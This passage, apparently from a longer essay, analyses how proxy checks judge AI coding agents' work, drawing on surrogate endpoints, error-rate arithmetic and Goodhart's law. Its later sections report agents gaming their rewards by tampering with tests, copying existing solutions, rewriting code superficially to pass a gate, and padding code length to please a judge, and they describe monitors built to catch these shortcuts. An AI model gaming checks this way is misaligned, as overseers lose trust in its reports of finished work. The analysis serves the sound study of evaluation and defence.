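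Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who smokes and exercises regularly. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer, neither figure is obviously the right one for this person. Similarly, run 1,001 is both a short change and a correction of a single wrong number. The team has 200 examples of short changes, but perhaps none of such corrections. The problem extends beyond line counts, since one can also group witnesses by how nervous they are or by how much detail they give. Choosing the group always takes some knowledge of the case.

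Pardo's idea of safety leads to a similar answer. The system could easily be wrong to fail a short change if developers send small fixes every week, but a mistake is much less likely if it accepts only one kind of feature request. Designers of robots face the same limitation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of judging what robots do, including SAFE, which predicts failures from a robot's internal signals. SAFE's designers set its alarm threshold from past runs to limit how often it flags a successful one. The guarantee holds if new runs resemble the old ones, but it can fail when the robot gets an unfamiliar task.

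The record alone therefore justifies asking someone to look at run 1,001, which means reading one line, but not failing the run. To fail runs on line count alone, the team would have to know that good work on this task must be longer, or show that new runs resemble the old ones and accept a known rate of mistakes.

### Examining the link on each run

The third premise, that a check doesn't test whether its link to J holds, is often true of the check alone. But a second check can sometimes test the link with little extra work. If a report seems to be missing, a program can search the agent's other folders for the file name and look again a minute later. This rules out two common causes of false alarms.

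Tests allow something close to an experiment. After the billing fix passes all 212 tests, the system can undo the fix and run the same tests on the old code. If all 212 still pass, the first result is no evidence that the fault is gone. If the January test now fails, its result depends on the fix. This comparison directly checks whether the fix caused the test to pass in this particular run, but it requires running the tests twice.

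The experiment has limits, because the old code is only one of many bad versions. A test that detects the missing 31st may not detect a new fault that the agent introduced in the handling of leap years. The second check also depends on its own assumptions, such as that the system really restored the old code. Adding more checks can't eliminate this regress, because each check brings new assumptions, but the regress does no harm if each assumption is easier to confirm than the last.

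A check on a link needs evidence that the first check did not use. Wan and colleagues describe methods that judge a robot's action by signals from the same model that chose it, such as the model's certainty. These scores measure how familiar or reliable the action looks to the model, so a failure that looks familiar can score highly. A camera may reveal a mistake that rereading the score won't, for example by showing that a cup the robot was meant to move is still on the table.

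### The price of a further look

The fourth premise assumes that more scrutiny is the cautious choice. That is reasonable only if someone can provide the scrutiny in time and does it well.

Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes an agent that spent five minutes documenting one of a customer's 150 modules of COBOL, an old programming language still common in business software, and produced more than 2,500 words. The customer's experts had chosen the module because it was fairly self-contained. When asked whether the document was what they expected, they scanned the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good at first glance. At that length, documents for all 150 modules would total about 375,000 words. Sending every document to a person would formally satisfy the strict rule, but the person would be judging each one by its opening lines.

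The article recommends asking experts smaller questions. The team can list the business rules that the agent extracted and ask an expert to confirm or correct each one, rather than ask whether a document is correct. This makes the human check more informative, but it still takes an expert's time.

Careful reviewers also make mistakes. In METR's larger study, maintainers rejected some human repairs that their own projects had once merged. Suppose a proxy is wrong on 2% of a team's runs and the team's reviewers are wrong on 10%. If the reviewers' decision always replaces the proxy's, requiring human review will produce more mistakes and cost more. This resembles the choice between the two justice systems, and the argument of Enoch and colleagues favours the more accurate method. But their thought experiment stipulates which system is more accurate, whereas a team has to find out, and it must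 estimate the proxy's 2% error rate from labelled runs like the ones the proxy will decide.

Sometimes there is no time for a person to look. According to Wan and colleagues, one wrong movement can damage a robot, so a safety check may have only milliseconds to stop it. They find that robot checks which give earlier and more frequent verdicts, using fewer resources, generally produce high scores that reveal less about whether the task succeeded. A weak early warning may still justify stopping the arm, because losing a few seconds to an unnecessary stop is better than risking a collision that could destroy it. Delay can also harm other people, as it would have in Meiklejohn's outage if the repair had waited for the gate.

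The fourth premise holds only against links that nobody has examined. A team can examine a link by checking it on each run, by checking it on a representative sample of past runs, or by reasoning from what the task requires. If it has done none of these, it doesn't know how often the proxy is wrong, so it has no grounds for preferring the proxy to a tired reviewer.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

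The same considerations help settle a dispute about where to put quick checks. Kawazoe, who deleted the guard that compared file names, advises teams not to put a proxy for behaviour in front of a check that already tests behaviour. The proxy's one real advantage is that it can stop a bad run before the slow check starts. Kawazoe thinks this is almost never worthwhile with agents, because the proxies are wrong too often.

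Microsoft recommends building checks in layers. For generated code, the first check is whether the program compiles, meaning it can be translated into a form the computer can run. Style checks, security scans and unit tests follow, and the last layer runs the new system alongside the old one on live traffic. For each layer, the team writes down what resources the check uses and what it proves. The author presents the list as a personal view and reports no error rates.

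Both engineers let an early failure prevent later checks. Kawazoe's remaining checks also run in sequence. The project's standard commands run first, and the commands for the particular ticket run only if those pass. The engineers' advice conflicts only if the early check can reject good work.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. The full tests take five minutes per run, a quick check takes one second, and redoing a run takes the agent 30 minutes. The table compares two quick checks that a team might run first.

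| First check | Bad runs stopped | Good runs stopped | Testing time saved | Agent time to redo the good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program compile? | 15 | 0 | 75 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Have all the files named in the ticket changed? | 15 | 6 | 105 minutes | 180 minutes |

A program that can't be compiled can't do what the ticket asks, so the compilation check loses no good work, provided that the compiler itself is set up correctly. Putting it first changes only the cost. The file check saves more testing time, but the team loses more than it gains because six good runs have to be repeated. In general, an early check that stops runs saves resources when

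f × C > c + g × R,

where f is the share of all runs that it stops, C is the cost of the later checks, c is the cost of the early check, g is the share of all runs that are good but stopped, and R is the cost of replacing one of them. If an early fail is conclusive, g is zero, and the early check pays for itself as soon as it stops enough bad runs. If it is not conclusive, the saving depends on how expensive good work is to replace.

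The harm from a false fail also depends on what happens next. A false alarm about formatting may waste only a minute if the agent can try again, as in Kawazoe's system, but one that discards the whole run wastes much more. The team could also let the file check flag runs without stopping them. Flagging saves no testing time, but a list of unchanged files may help someone find an omission.

Passing an early check should only move the work on to the next check. The Microsoft article notes that what is easy to verify is usually also easy for the model to get right. Successful compilation is therefore little evidence that the January totals are correct, and a team that becomes less careful once the code compiles would be better off without that early check.

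### An amended rule

The strict rule is right about unexamined links, but it is wrong to treat all links between M and J alike. If M and J are the same quantity, there is no link to examine. If one implies the other, a team can examine the link in advance by reasoning about the task, and one of the check's two results, pass or fail, is conclusive. If M and J are only associated, the link may not hold in a particular run. The rule should therefore be amended to distinguish these cases.

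*A check that measures the judged quantity may issue both verdicts. A check related to it by a one-way implication may issue only the verdict that the implication makes conclusive. A check that is only associated with it may issue a signal, unless further conditions hold.*

| Relation between M and J | A pass is | A fail is |
|---|---|---|
| M is J | A verdict | A verdict |
| J ⇒ M (good work always passes) | A signal | A verdict |
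| M ⇒ J (only good work passes) | A verdict | A signal |
| M and J are associated | A signal, unless further conditions hold | A signal, unless further conditions hold |

The further conditions concern how often the check is wrong, what its mistakes cost and whether new runs resemble those used to test it.

An implication has to follow from what the task requires, and a record without exceptions is not enough to establish it. Every good change in the thousand runs had at least ten lines, but nothing about programming requires a good change to be that long. A check may fail a run for an empty change once someone has shown that the fault is in the code, because no agent can repair the code without changing it.

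Under the amended rule, a failed January test is enough to reject the billing fix without human review if the test's expected total is correct and the test ran properly. Passing all 212 tests is enough to accept the fix only if the team also knows how often bad fixes pass them and can tolerate that many mistakes.

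## When a proxy with known error rates may decide

Under the amended rule, a check that is merely associated with the judged quantity may decide only if further conditions hold. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Fleming and Powers (2012) explain in *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints In Clinical Trials* that a trial can measure directly how patients feel, function and survive, or it can use an indirect measure such as a laboratory test. Deaths may take years to accumulate, so an indirect measure can make a trial much shorter and smaller. An indirect measure used in place of the true outcome is called a *surrogate endpoint*.

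### Drugs that improved the surrogate

Among heart patients, certain irregular heartbeats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on heart attack survivors. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991) gives the deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

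| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The patients were chosen because the drugs improved their surrogate, but the drugs more than doubled their death rate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome.

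Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had set out what a surrogate must do. If researchers test whether two treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate, the result must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Prentice gave two main conditions for this. In simplified notation, with T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, they are

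P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S) and P(T | S) ≠ P(T).

The first condition means that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help them predict the outcome any better. The second means that the surrogate gives some information about the outcome. Prentice also excluded cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate but the resulting changes in risk cancel out on average. The first condition failed in CAST because patients on the drugs died more often than their heartbeats alone would have suggested.

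Whether the conditions hold depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a check that works for comparing two versions of one agent may not work for comparing agents from different companies.

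Baker and Kramer (2003) showed in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* that even a perfect correlation between a proxy and the true outcome is not enough to justify relying on the proxy. Suppose a check scores two agents' work out of 100. For agent A, the true quality of each piece of work equals its score. Agent B writes in a style that earns 20 extra points without improving the work, so its true quality is always the score minus 20. Within each agent's work, score and quality correlate perfectly. If A's average score is 60 and B's is 70, B appears better by 10 points, but its average quality is 50, 10 points below A's.

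*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that this gap is common in medicine. Proposed surrogates usually predict how individual patients will do, but less often predict which treatment will do better. Prentice's first condition would rule out such surrogates, but *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes it as a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A more practical approach for checks on agents is to accept that the check makes mistakes, measure how often, and work out whether the results are still good enough for the decision.

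### One check on 1,000 runs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, 900 good and 100 bad, and a check classifies 80% of each group correctly.

| | Good runs | Bad runs | Total | Share of these results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 720 | 20 | 740 | 97% |
| Fail | 180 | 80 | 260 | 31% |

More than two thirds of the runs the check fails are good. It makes mistakes at the same rate on good and bad runs, but there are nine times as many good runs. The check is right 80% of the time, while a program that passed every run would be right 90%.

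The check is much more useful as a signal. If people review the 260 runs that failed it, they see 26% of the work and find 80 of the 100 bad runs. If they reviewed 260 runs chosen at random, they would find about 26 bad runs.

In general, let q be the share of runs that are good, a the false fail rate and b the false pass rate. Then

P(good | pass) = q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b]

P(bad | fail) = (1 − q)(1 − b) / [(1 − q)(1 − b) + qa].

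With a and b both at 20%, the results depend heavily on the agent:

| Share of runs that are good | Passes that are right | Fails that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 4% |

A check is more accurate than passing every run only if more than half of the runs it fails are bad. This check meets that condition only when fewer than 80% of the runs are good. A team that lets the check reject a weak agent's work may therefore have to stop doing so when it adopts a better agent, even if the check's error rates stay the same.

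### What a mistake costs

Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let H be the cost of accepting a bad run, W the cost of rejecting a good one, and p the chance that a run which failed the check is bad. If nobody is going to look at the run, rejecting it is better than accepting it when

p × H > (1 − p) × W.

In the example, p is 80/260, so rejecting is better if accepting a bad run does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A fail can therefore be a sound reason to reject work even when most fails are wrong.

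Usually the team can also have someone review the run, at a cost K. Suppose accepting a bad run costs $300, rejecting a good one costs $30 and a review costs $10. Rejecting a bad run costs nothing extra, because the agent must redo the work anyway. If reviewers are always right, the 1,000 runs cost the following amounts.

| Policy | Bad runs accepted | Good runs rejected | Runs reviewed | Total cost |
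|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | $30,000 |
| Accept passes and reject fails | 20 | 180 | 0 | $11,400 |
| Accept passes and review fails | 20 | 0 | 260 | $8,600 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 |

The cheapest policy is to accept the runs that pass the check and send the ones that fail to reviewers. Its cost depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are, though. If they misjudge 10% of both the good and the bad runs they see, they will accept 8 bad runs and reject 18 good ones. The total cost is then $11,540, slightly more than letting the check decide alone.

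Many checks produce a score instead of a pass or a fail. If the team knows how often runs with a given score turn out to be bad, it can let the check *abstain*, that is, return no verdict and send the run to a reviewer. With reliable reviewers, the costs determine when it should do so:

- Accept the run if the chance that it is bad is below K/H, here 3.3%.
- Reject it if that chance is above 1 − K/W, here 67%.
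- Otherwise, send it for review.

If the check in the example passes a run, there is a 2.7% chance that the run is bad, which is just low enough to accept. If the check fails the run, the chance is 31%, which is well inside the range for review.

A check should also abstain if it could not run properly, for example because the test server was down. Anyone who reports the accuracy of a check that abstains should also report how many runs it decided. A check that decides only the easiest tenth of the runs may get 99% of those right and still leave reviewers with nearly all the work.

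### A gate that fired 198 times

A team can't do this arithmetic if it knows only how often its check fails a run. Yeo's *The Gate Fired 198 Times. I Called It "Working"* describes a gate in a system where a coding agent writes programs to pass tests. The gate blocked substandard code and sent it back to the agent. It had blocked 198 pieces of code, and Yeo took that number as evidence that it was working well.

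Yeo then compared each blocked case with the written acceptance criteria for its task, such as the tests the code had to pass. A large share of the blocked code met those criteria. The gate had rejected it for its internal structure, which the task did not specify. Yeo gives no error rate, and because the review covered only blocked code, it could not show how much bad code the gate had let through.

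After a wrongful block, the agent typically rewrote the code in a form the gate accepted without changing what the code did. This looked like an improvement in the records, which made the gate seem effective. After a justified block, the agent tended to stay stuck on the same fault until it fixed it. Yeo now checks what changed between attempts and whether the reasons for blocks refer to real defects or to one superficial feature. These methods depend on a system that retries blocked work, and Yeo does not claim that they would suit other systems.

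The gate's tests had not revealed the problem because they contained only code that it should block, so a gate that blocked everything would also have passed them.

### Estimating the error rates

Researchers often skip this step. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating language models and agents, and 26 of them reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the share for the whole field may be lower.

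A team that wants to know its check's error rates should first define the judged quantity precisely enough that two people could apply the definition to the same run. Expertise does not make up for a vague definition. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of a model's replies about mental health. Their agreement was −0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Caban concludes that the property was too loosely defined for anyone to measure reliably.

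Next, the team draws a random sample from the runs that the check will have to judge. The sample must include passes, because the team can't learn how many bad runs got through by labelling only the fails. Suppose the team in the example labels 50 of the 260 fails and finds 15 bad runs, then labels 100 of the 740 passes and finds 3. That scales up to 78 bad runs among the fails and about 22 among the passes, so the check seems to catch 78% of bad runs. But 3 is a small count, so the true share of bad runs among the passes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, or about 5 to 63 runs. Even if the figure for the fails were exact, the check might catch anywhere from 55% to 94% of bad runs.

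The people who label the runs should not see the check's results, which could influence their labels. A team that uses language models as labellers should verify some of their work by hand. Caban had three models classify the 55 papers and quote the sentences that supported their answers. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers.

The team should also run the check on a few submissions whose quality it already knows, including some clearly bad work, an empty submission, and good work in an unusual form, which Yeo's tests lacked. These cases can expose a fault quickly, but they should not count towards the error rates, because the team chose them deliberately.

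The team should read every run on which the check and the label disagree. Sometimes the check is wrong, sometimes the label is, and sometimes the definition of good work does not cover the case. The team should also read some of the runs on which they agree, because correcting only the labels that disagree with the check will make it look better than it is. Labels that are wrong in the same way as the check would go uncorrected.

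### When a sample contains no errors

A check that makes no mistakes in a sample may still make them later. If its true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 300 cases, about 1%.

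The exact formula is better for small samples. The write check in Im's study caught all 11 confirmed forbidden changes. With n = 11, e is 24%, so a check that catches only 76% of such changes could have produced the same result. The true range may be wider if several of the 11 came from the same task, because they would then amount to fewer than 11 independent observations.

The n in this formula counts only the cases on which the check could have made the mistake in question. To show that a false pass rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 bad runs, and the check must reject all of them. If one run in ten is bad, the team has to label about 3,000 randomly chosen runs to find that many. For rare and serious faults, having people review all the relevant runs may take less work than proving that a check can replace them.

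The estimates also apply only to runs like those in the sample. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the results of CAST too broadly, extending findings about heart attack survivors to patients with other heart conditions. A team should estimate the rates again when it changes the agent or the kind of task, especially if it has trained the agent on the check. It can also keep sending a small random share of passes to reviewers to detect whether the false pass rate rises.

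### Correcting an average

Once a team knows the error rates, it can estimate the share of good runs without labelling any more of them. The share of runs that pass, P, consists of good runs that pass correctly and bad runs that pass by mistake:

P = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

Solving for q gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

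q = (P − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, 74% of the runs pass and both error rates are 20%, so q = 0.54/0.60 = 90%, the true share.

The correction fixes the average but not the individual results. It shows that the agent produced about 900 good runs, although only 740 passed, but it doesn't identify the 180 good runs among the 260 that failed. Each failed run still has a 31% chance of being bad. A company can therefore use the corrected figure to decide whether the agent is worth paying for, but not whether to send a particular bill to a customer.

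A check with high error rates can still be used to compare two agents, provided the rates are the same for both. The difference in pass rates then equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, so in the example a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. The agents have equal pass rates exactly when they produce equal shares of good work. Such a check satisfies Prentice's definition of a surrogate but does not meet his first condition, because work that passes is still less likely to be good if it comes from the weaker agent.

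If the error rates differ between agents, the correction can give a wrong estimate. Suppose 60% of a second agent's runs are good, but its bad work is more convincing and passes 40% of the time. Its pass rate is 64%. Applying the first agent's error rates gives an estimate of 73%, 13 points too high. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 1 − a − b. This divisor approaches zero as a + b approaches 100%, where the check is no better than chance and the formula gives no estimate.

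### Multiplying across stages

An evaluation can go wrong at several stages, and it is tempting to multiply the losses. Caban proposes the formula

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃,

where V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ the validity of the simulated customers and V₃ the validity of the scoring. An evaluation that loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third would keep at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%.

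The formula multiplies quantities of different kinds, so their product has no obvious meaning. V₁ depends on how far the benchmark's mix of tasks is from an ideal mix, V₂ is a correlation between results with simulated and real customers, and V₃ is a coefficient of agreement between raters, which can be negative. Losses at one stage can still add to losses at another. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which replacing one simulated customer with another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 points, and no improvement in the scoring could repair that.

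Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, does not claim to have proved it, and states that it assumes independent stages. Caban also does not calculate a total for any real benchmark. Three of the four benchmarks examined use a fixed scoring rule, so they have no rater agreement to use for V₃. The values for V₁ are also rough. An agent can pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, so Caban sets V₁ to 0.62 and applies that value to the shop tasks.

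Multiplication is justified for probabilities, if each one is conditional on the stages before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Suppose the task is sound in 90% of runs, the simulated customer behaves realistically in 80% of those, and the scoring works in 95% of the runs that remain. All three stages are then sound in 68% of runs. The share of correct verdicts will be at least that high, and probably higher, because a run can get the right verdict despite a fault. For example, an agent that would have failed with a realistic customer may also fail with an unrealistic one.

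Multiplying separately measured rates is also valid only if the faults are independent. When each of three stages is faulty in 10% of runs, all three are sound in 73% of runs if the faults are independent, 90% if they always occur in the same runs, and 70% if no run has more than one.

The same caution applies when a team adds a second check to catch what the first one misses. If each check passes 20% of bad runs and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad runs will pass both. If both checks miss the same bad runs, as two billing tests that both use April might, 20% will still pass. Adding model judges may not help much either. In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, one model judge agreed with people better than a panel of three did (a kappa of 0.57 against 0.43). A team can count how many runs in a labelled set of bad runs pass both checks, instead of multiplying the two error rates.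 It should also count the good runs that fail, because requiring two checks usually rejects more good work than requiring one.

### Variation between runs

An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next, even when the check is perfect. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in web applications, the same agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although each attempt began from an identical state.

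Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this matters for a whole benchmark. They tested three models, each with two harnesses and two settings for *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A new model's lead of two or three points over its predecessor in one attempt at the benchmark may therefore be due to chance.

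Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. Small differences in how computers carry out and group calculations can still change a word. The agents' attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text and could then follow quite different strategies.

For the model DeepSWE-preview with one of the harnesses, Bjarnason and colleagues report three measures of success:

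| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 34.4% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 52.9% |
| Success in all five attempts | 15.5% |

A user who makes five attempts benefits from the 52.9% only if a check can identify the attempt that succeeded. The gaps were narrower for a stronger model, Devstral 2, which succeeded at least once on 76.2% of tasks and every time on 49.1%. All three models are much weaker than today's best, whose results may vary less.

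According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 attempts at the benchmark, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed to detect it.

This variation matters when choosing between agents, but not when deciding whether to accept one finished bug fix, because the fix is good or bad however the agent's other attempts turned out. More attempts will average out the luck, but not a mistake that every attempt shares. If a test wrongly passes a certain kind of repair, it will do so in all 36 attempts. More attempts also won't remove the effect of a difference in memory limits, which alone moved scores by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment.

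## What changes when agents are trained or selected on the check

A team that estimates a check's error rates on a fixed set of runs learns how the check performs on those runs. But developers usually go on to select or train agents using the check's scores. They run an agent many times and keep the highest-scoring output, choose the model that passes most often, or train a model by *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour that earned a high score (the *reward*) more likely in future. These practices all favour runs in which the measured quantity M is high, whether because the work is good or because the check made a mistake. The resulting runs therefore tend to contain more of the check's mistakes than the runs the team examined.

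A check can lose its value even if failing it proves the work is bad. A missing report file still proves failure after training, but an agent rewarded when the file exists will soon create one every time, so the check will no longer catch abandoned runs.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

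| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors | The run that a model judge scores highest out of 100 is probably one it overrated |
| Extremal | The usual relation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values | Runs with more tests are usually better, but a run with 5,000 tests consists mostly of copies |
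| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | Good runs tend to end with detailed reports, so a team demands longer reports, but the code gets no better |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the proxy | An agent rewarded for passing tests changes the tests |

Regressional errors are the easiest to allow for, because a team can estimate them from ordinary runs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal errors occur outside the observed range, so a team can learn little about them from ordinary runs.

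Training an agent on a check can produce what Manheim and Garrabrant call a *cobra effect*. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In simplified notation, the reward adds the check's result to whatever the agent was already pursuing:

new goal = old goal + M.

The agent may then raise M by changing something that never varied while the team was studying the check. For example, if no agent had ever edited the test files, the team could not have learned from its records that editing them affects the pass rate.

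*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its experiments as unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately. It warns that its results might not hold once models can. Coding agents in 2026 do exploit faults in their tests, so results from the earlier models are a poor guide to how far a team can safely train on a check.

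### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a model judge gives each run a score M, which is the true quality of the work, J, plus an independent error, E:

M = J + E.

Let all three be measured from their averages, so that each is centred on zero, and let J and E be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected quality of a run with score m is then

m × Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(E)) = m/2.

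Because J and E have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average. The best of 100 runs scores about 35.5 on average, but its expected quality is 17.7. Selection still helps, since a run chosen at random has an expected quality of zero, but the score shows twice the real gain.

Now suppose the judge's errors have the same variance but are rare and large. The judge adds 100 points to one run in 200, subtracts 100 from another one in 200, and scores the rest exactly. The table shows the average score and quality of the run a team would select.

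| Runs to choose from | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: quality | Rare, large errors: score | Rare, large errors: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 19.5 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 55 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 110 | 11.0 |

With ten runs, the judge that makes rare, large errors is better because it is usually exact. But among 1,000 runs, it overrates about five by 100 points, and the run with the highest score is almost always one of those. The selected run is therefore worse, on average, than the best of ten. With a much larger pool, quality would rise again because the team would be choosing among many overrated runs.

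Errors without an upper limit can do more lasting harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study errors that follow a *power law*, a distribution in which very large values are much more common than in a normal one. If quality has an upper limit, stricter selection at first improves expected quality, but eventually reduces it to what it would have been with no selection. They roughly estimate that a check whose scores have a 0.99 correlation with quality could do harm if a team used it to select less than the top 14%. If exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, however, a very high score remains good evidence of quality.

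*Catastrophic Goodhart* considers the same problem in training, where developers often penalise a model for departing too far from its original behaviour. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, some trained models can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models it measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the danger may not apply to every check. A test suite that an agent can tamper with is probably more like the judge with rare, large errors, since tampering can turn a complete failure into a pass.

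Training can also make rare errors common. If a team only selects the best run from each batch, the next batch will contain about as many overrated runs as the last. If the team rewards the agent for overrated runs, the agent becomes more likely to produce similar ones, and an error that affected one run in 200 may come to affect most runs.

### Rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Binghai Wang, Chenlong Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, describes attempts to find good rewards for coding agents. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the *policy* is the model being trained. As the agent improves, developers therefore have to keep improving the check that supplies its reward.

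The team wants a verifier to be cheap enough to use throughout training, to cover as much as possible of what the user wants, and to resist exploitation. The team argues that most existing verifiers meet only two of these requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but cover little of what users want. Model judges are cheap and cover more, but a capable agent can exploit them. Expert reviewers cover a lot and are hard to exploit, but are too expensive to use throughout training.

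The researchers tried four kinds of reward.

| Source of the reward | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor of the agent's behaviour | Repairing existing software | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| A model judge that sees a web page in use | Building web pages | The score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' replies, which a model labels as positive, neutral or negative | Everyday programming | The score on an internal benchmark was 28.1%, compared with 14.8% after training that ignored the labels |
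| An agent that inspects and tests the finished program | Writing whole programs from a specification | With the same amount of training data, the score was 23.5, compared with 21.6 for data chosen at random |

The repair experiment gives the clearest evidence of a reward failing. The researchers first reviewed runs on the training tasks, and 60.0% of these runs passed the tests. In 4.3% of runs, the agent had found an existing solution instead of working one out, and 72.3% of those passed. Runs with other suspicious behaviour, such as tampering with the tests, usually passed less often than average. The researchers suggest this was because they had already closed some known loopholes.

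The researchers then added a monitor that checked the agent's commands, network access and edits, and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of new runs, and the researchers added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list. The results below are averages for three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
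|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone looking only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. During its training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of passes with no detected shortcut fell sharply.

A similar problem arose when the Qwen team trained models to build web pages. One judge scored pages from their code and static screenshots, and models learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had used answer length as a hypothetical example of causal Goodhart four years earlier. The team's other judge scored recordings of each page in use, as a program clicked buttons and filled in forms. Models trained on that judge did better on test tasks, and their code did not keep getting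 longer.

Scores that rank models well can still be poor rewards, because training relies on the scores of individual outputs. The judge that did not operate the page ranked eight models much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, depending on its settings), but it agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons of individual pages.

The agent that evaluated whole programs needed careful instructions. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired faults before grading the program. After several revisions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. Adding more rules reduced this to 59.6%. The evaluator also helped training only modestly. Training on all 19,050 available examples gave a score of 24.8, higher than the 23.5 from the 9,139 examples the evaluator selected, though training on the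 full set took more computation.

These experiments show that training can make a fixed set of tests misleading and that adding a monitor can help a great deal, but not that every fixed reward must fail. The main comparison was between a regularly updated monitor and no monitor, so it cannot show how much the updates contributed. A fixed monitor might have done nearly as well. The researchers also used the monitor to count shortcuts, so any it missed counted as honest work. The other three experiments measured what a new reward added, but did not test whether it would stop working as the agent improved.

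Taken literally, the general claim is false. The rules of Go have not changed as programs improved, and winning under those rules was a good enough reward to train programs that beat the best human players. The claim is more plausible for the team's main concern, tasks in which nobody has fully specified what the user wants. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly. But this limit is the same before and after training, so the theorem does not show that a verifier gets worse as agents improve.

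### Three time horizons for one model

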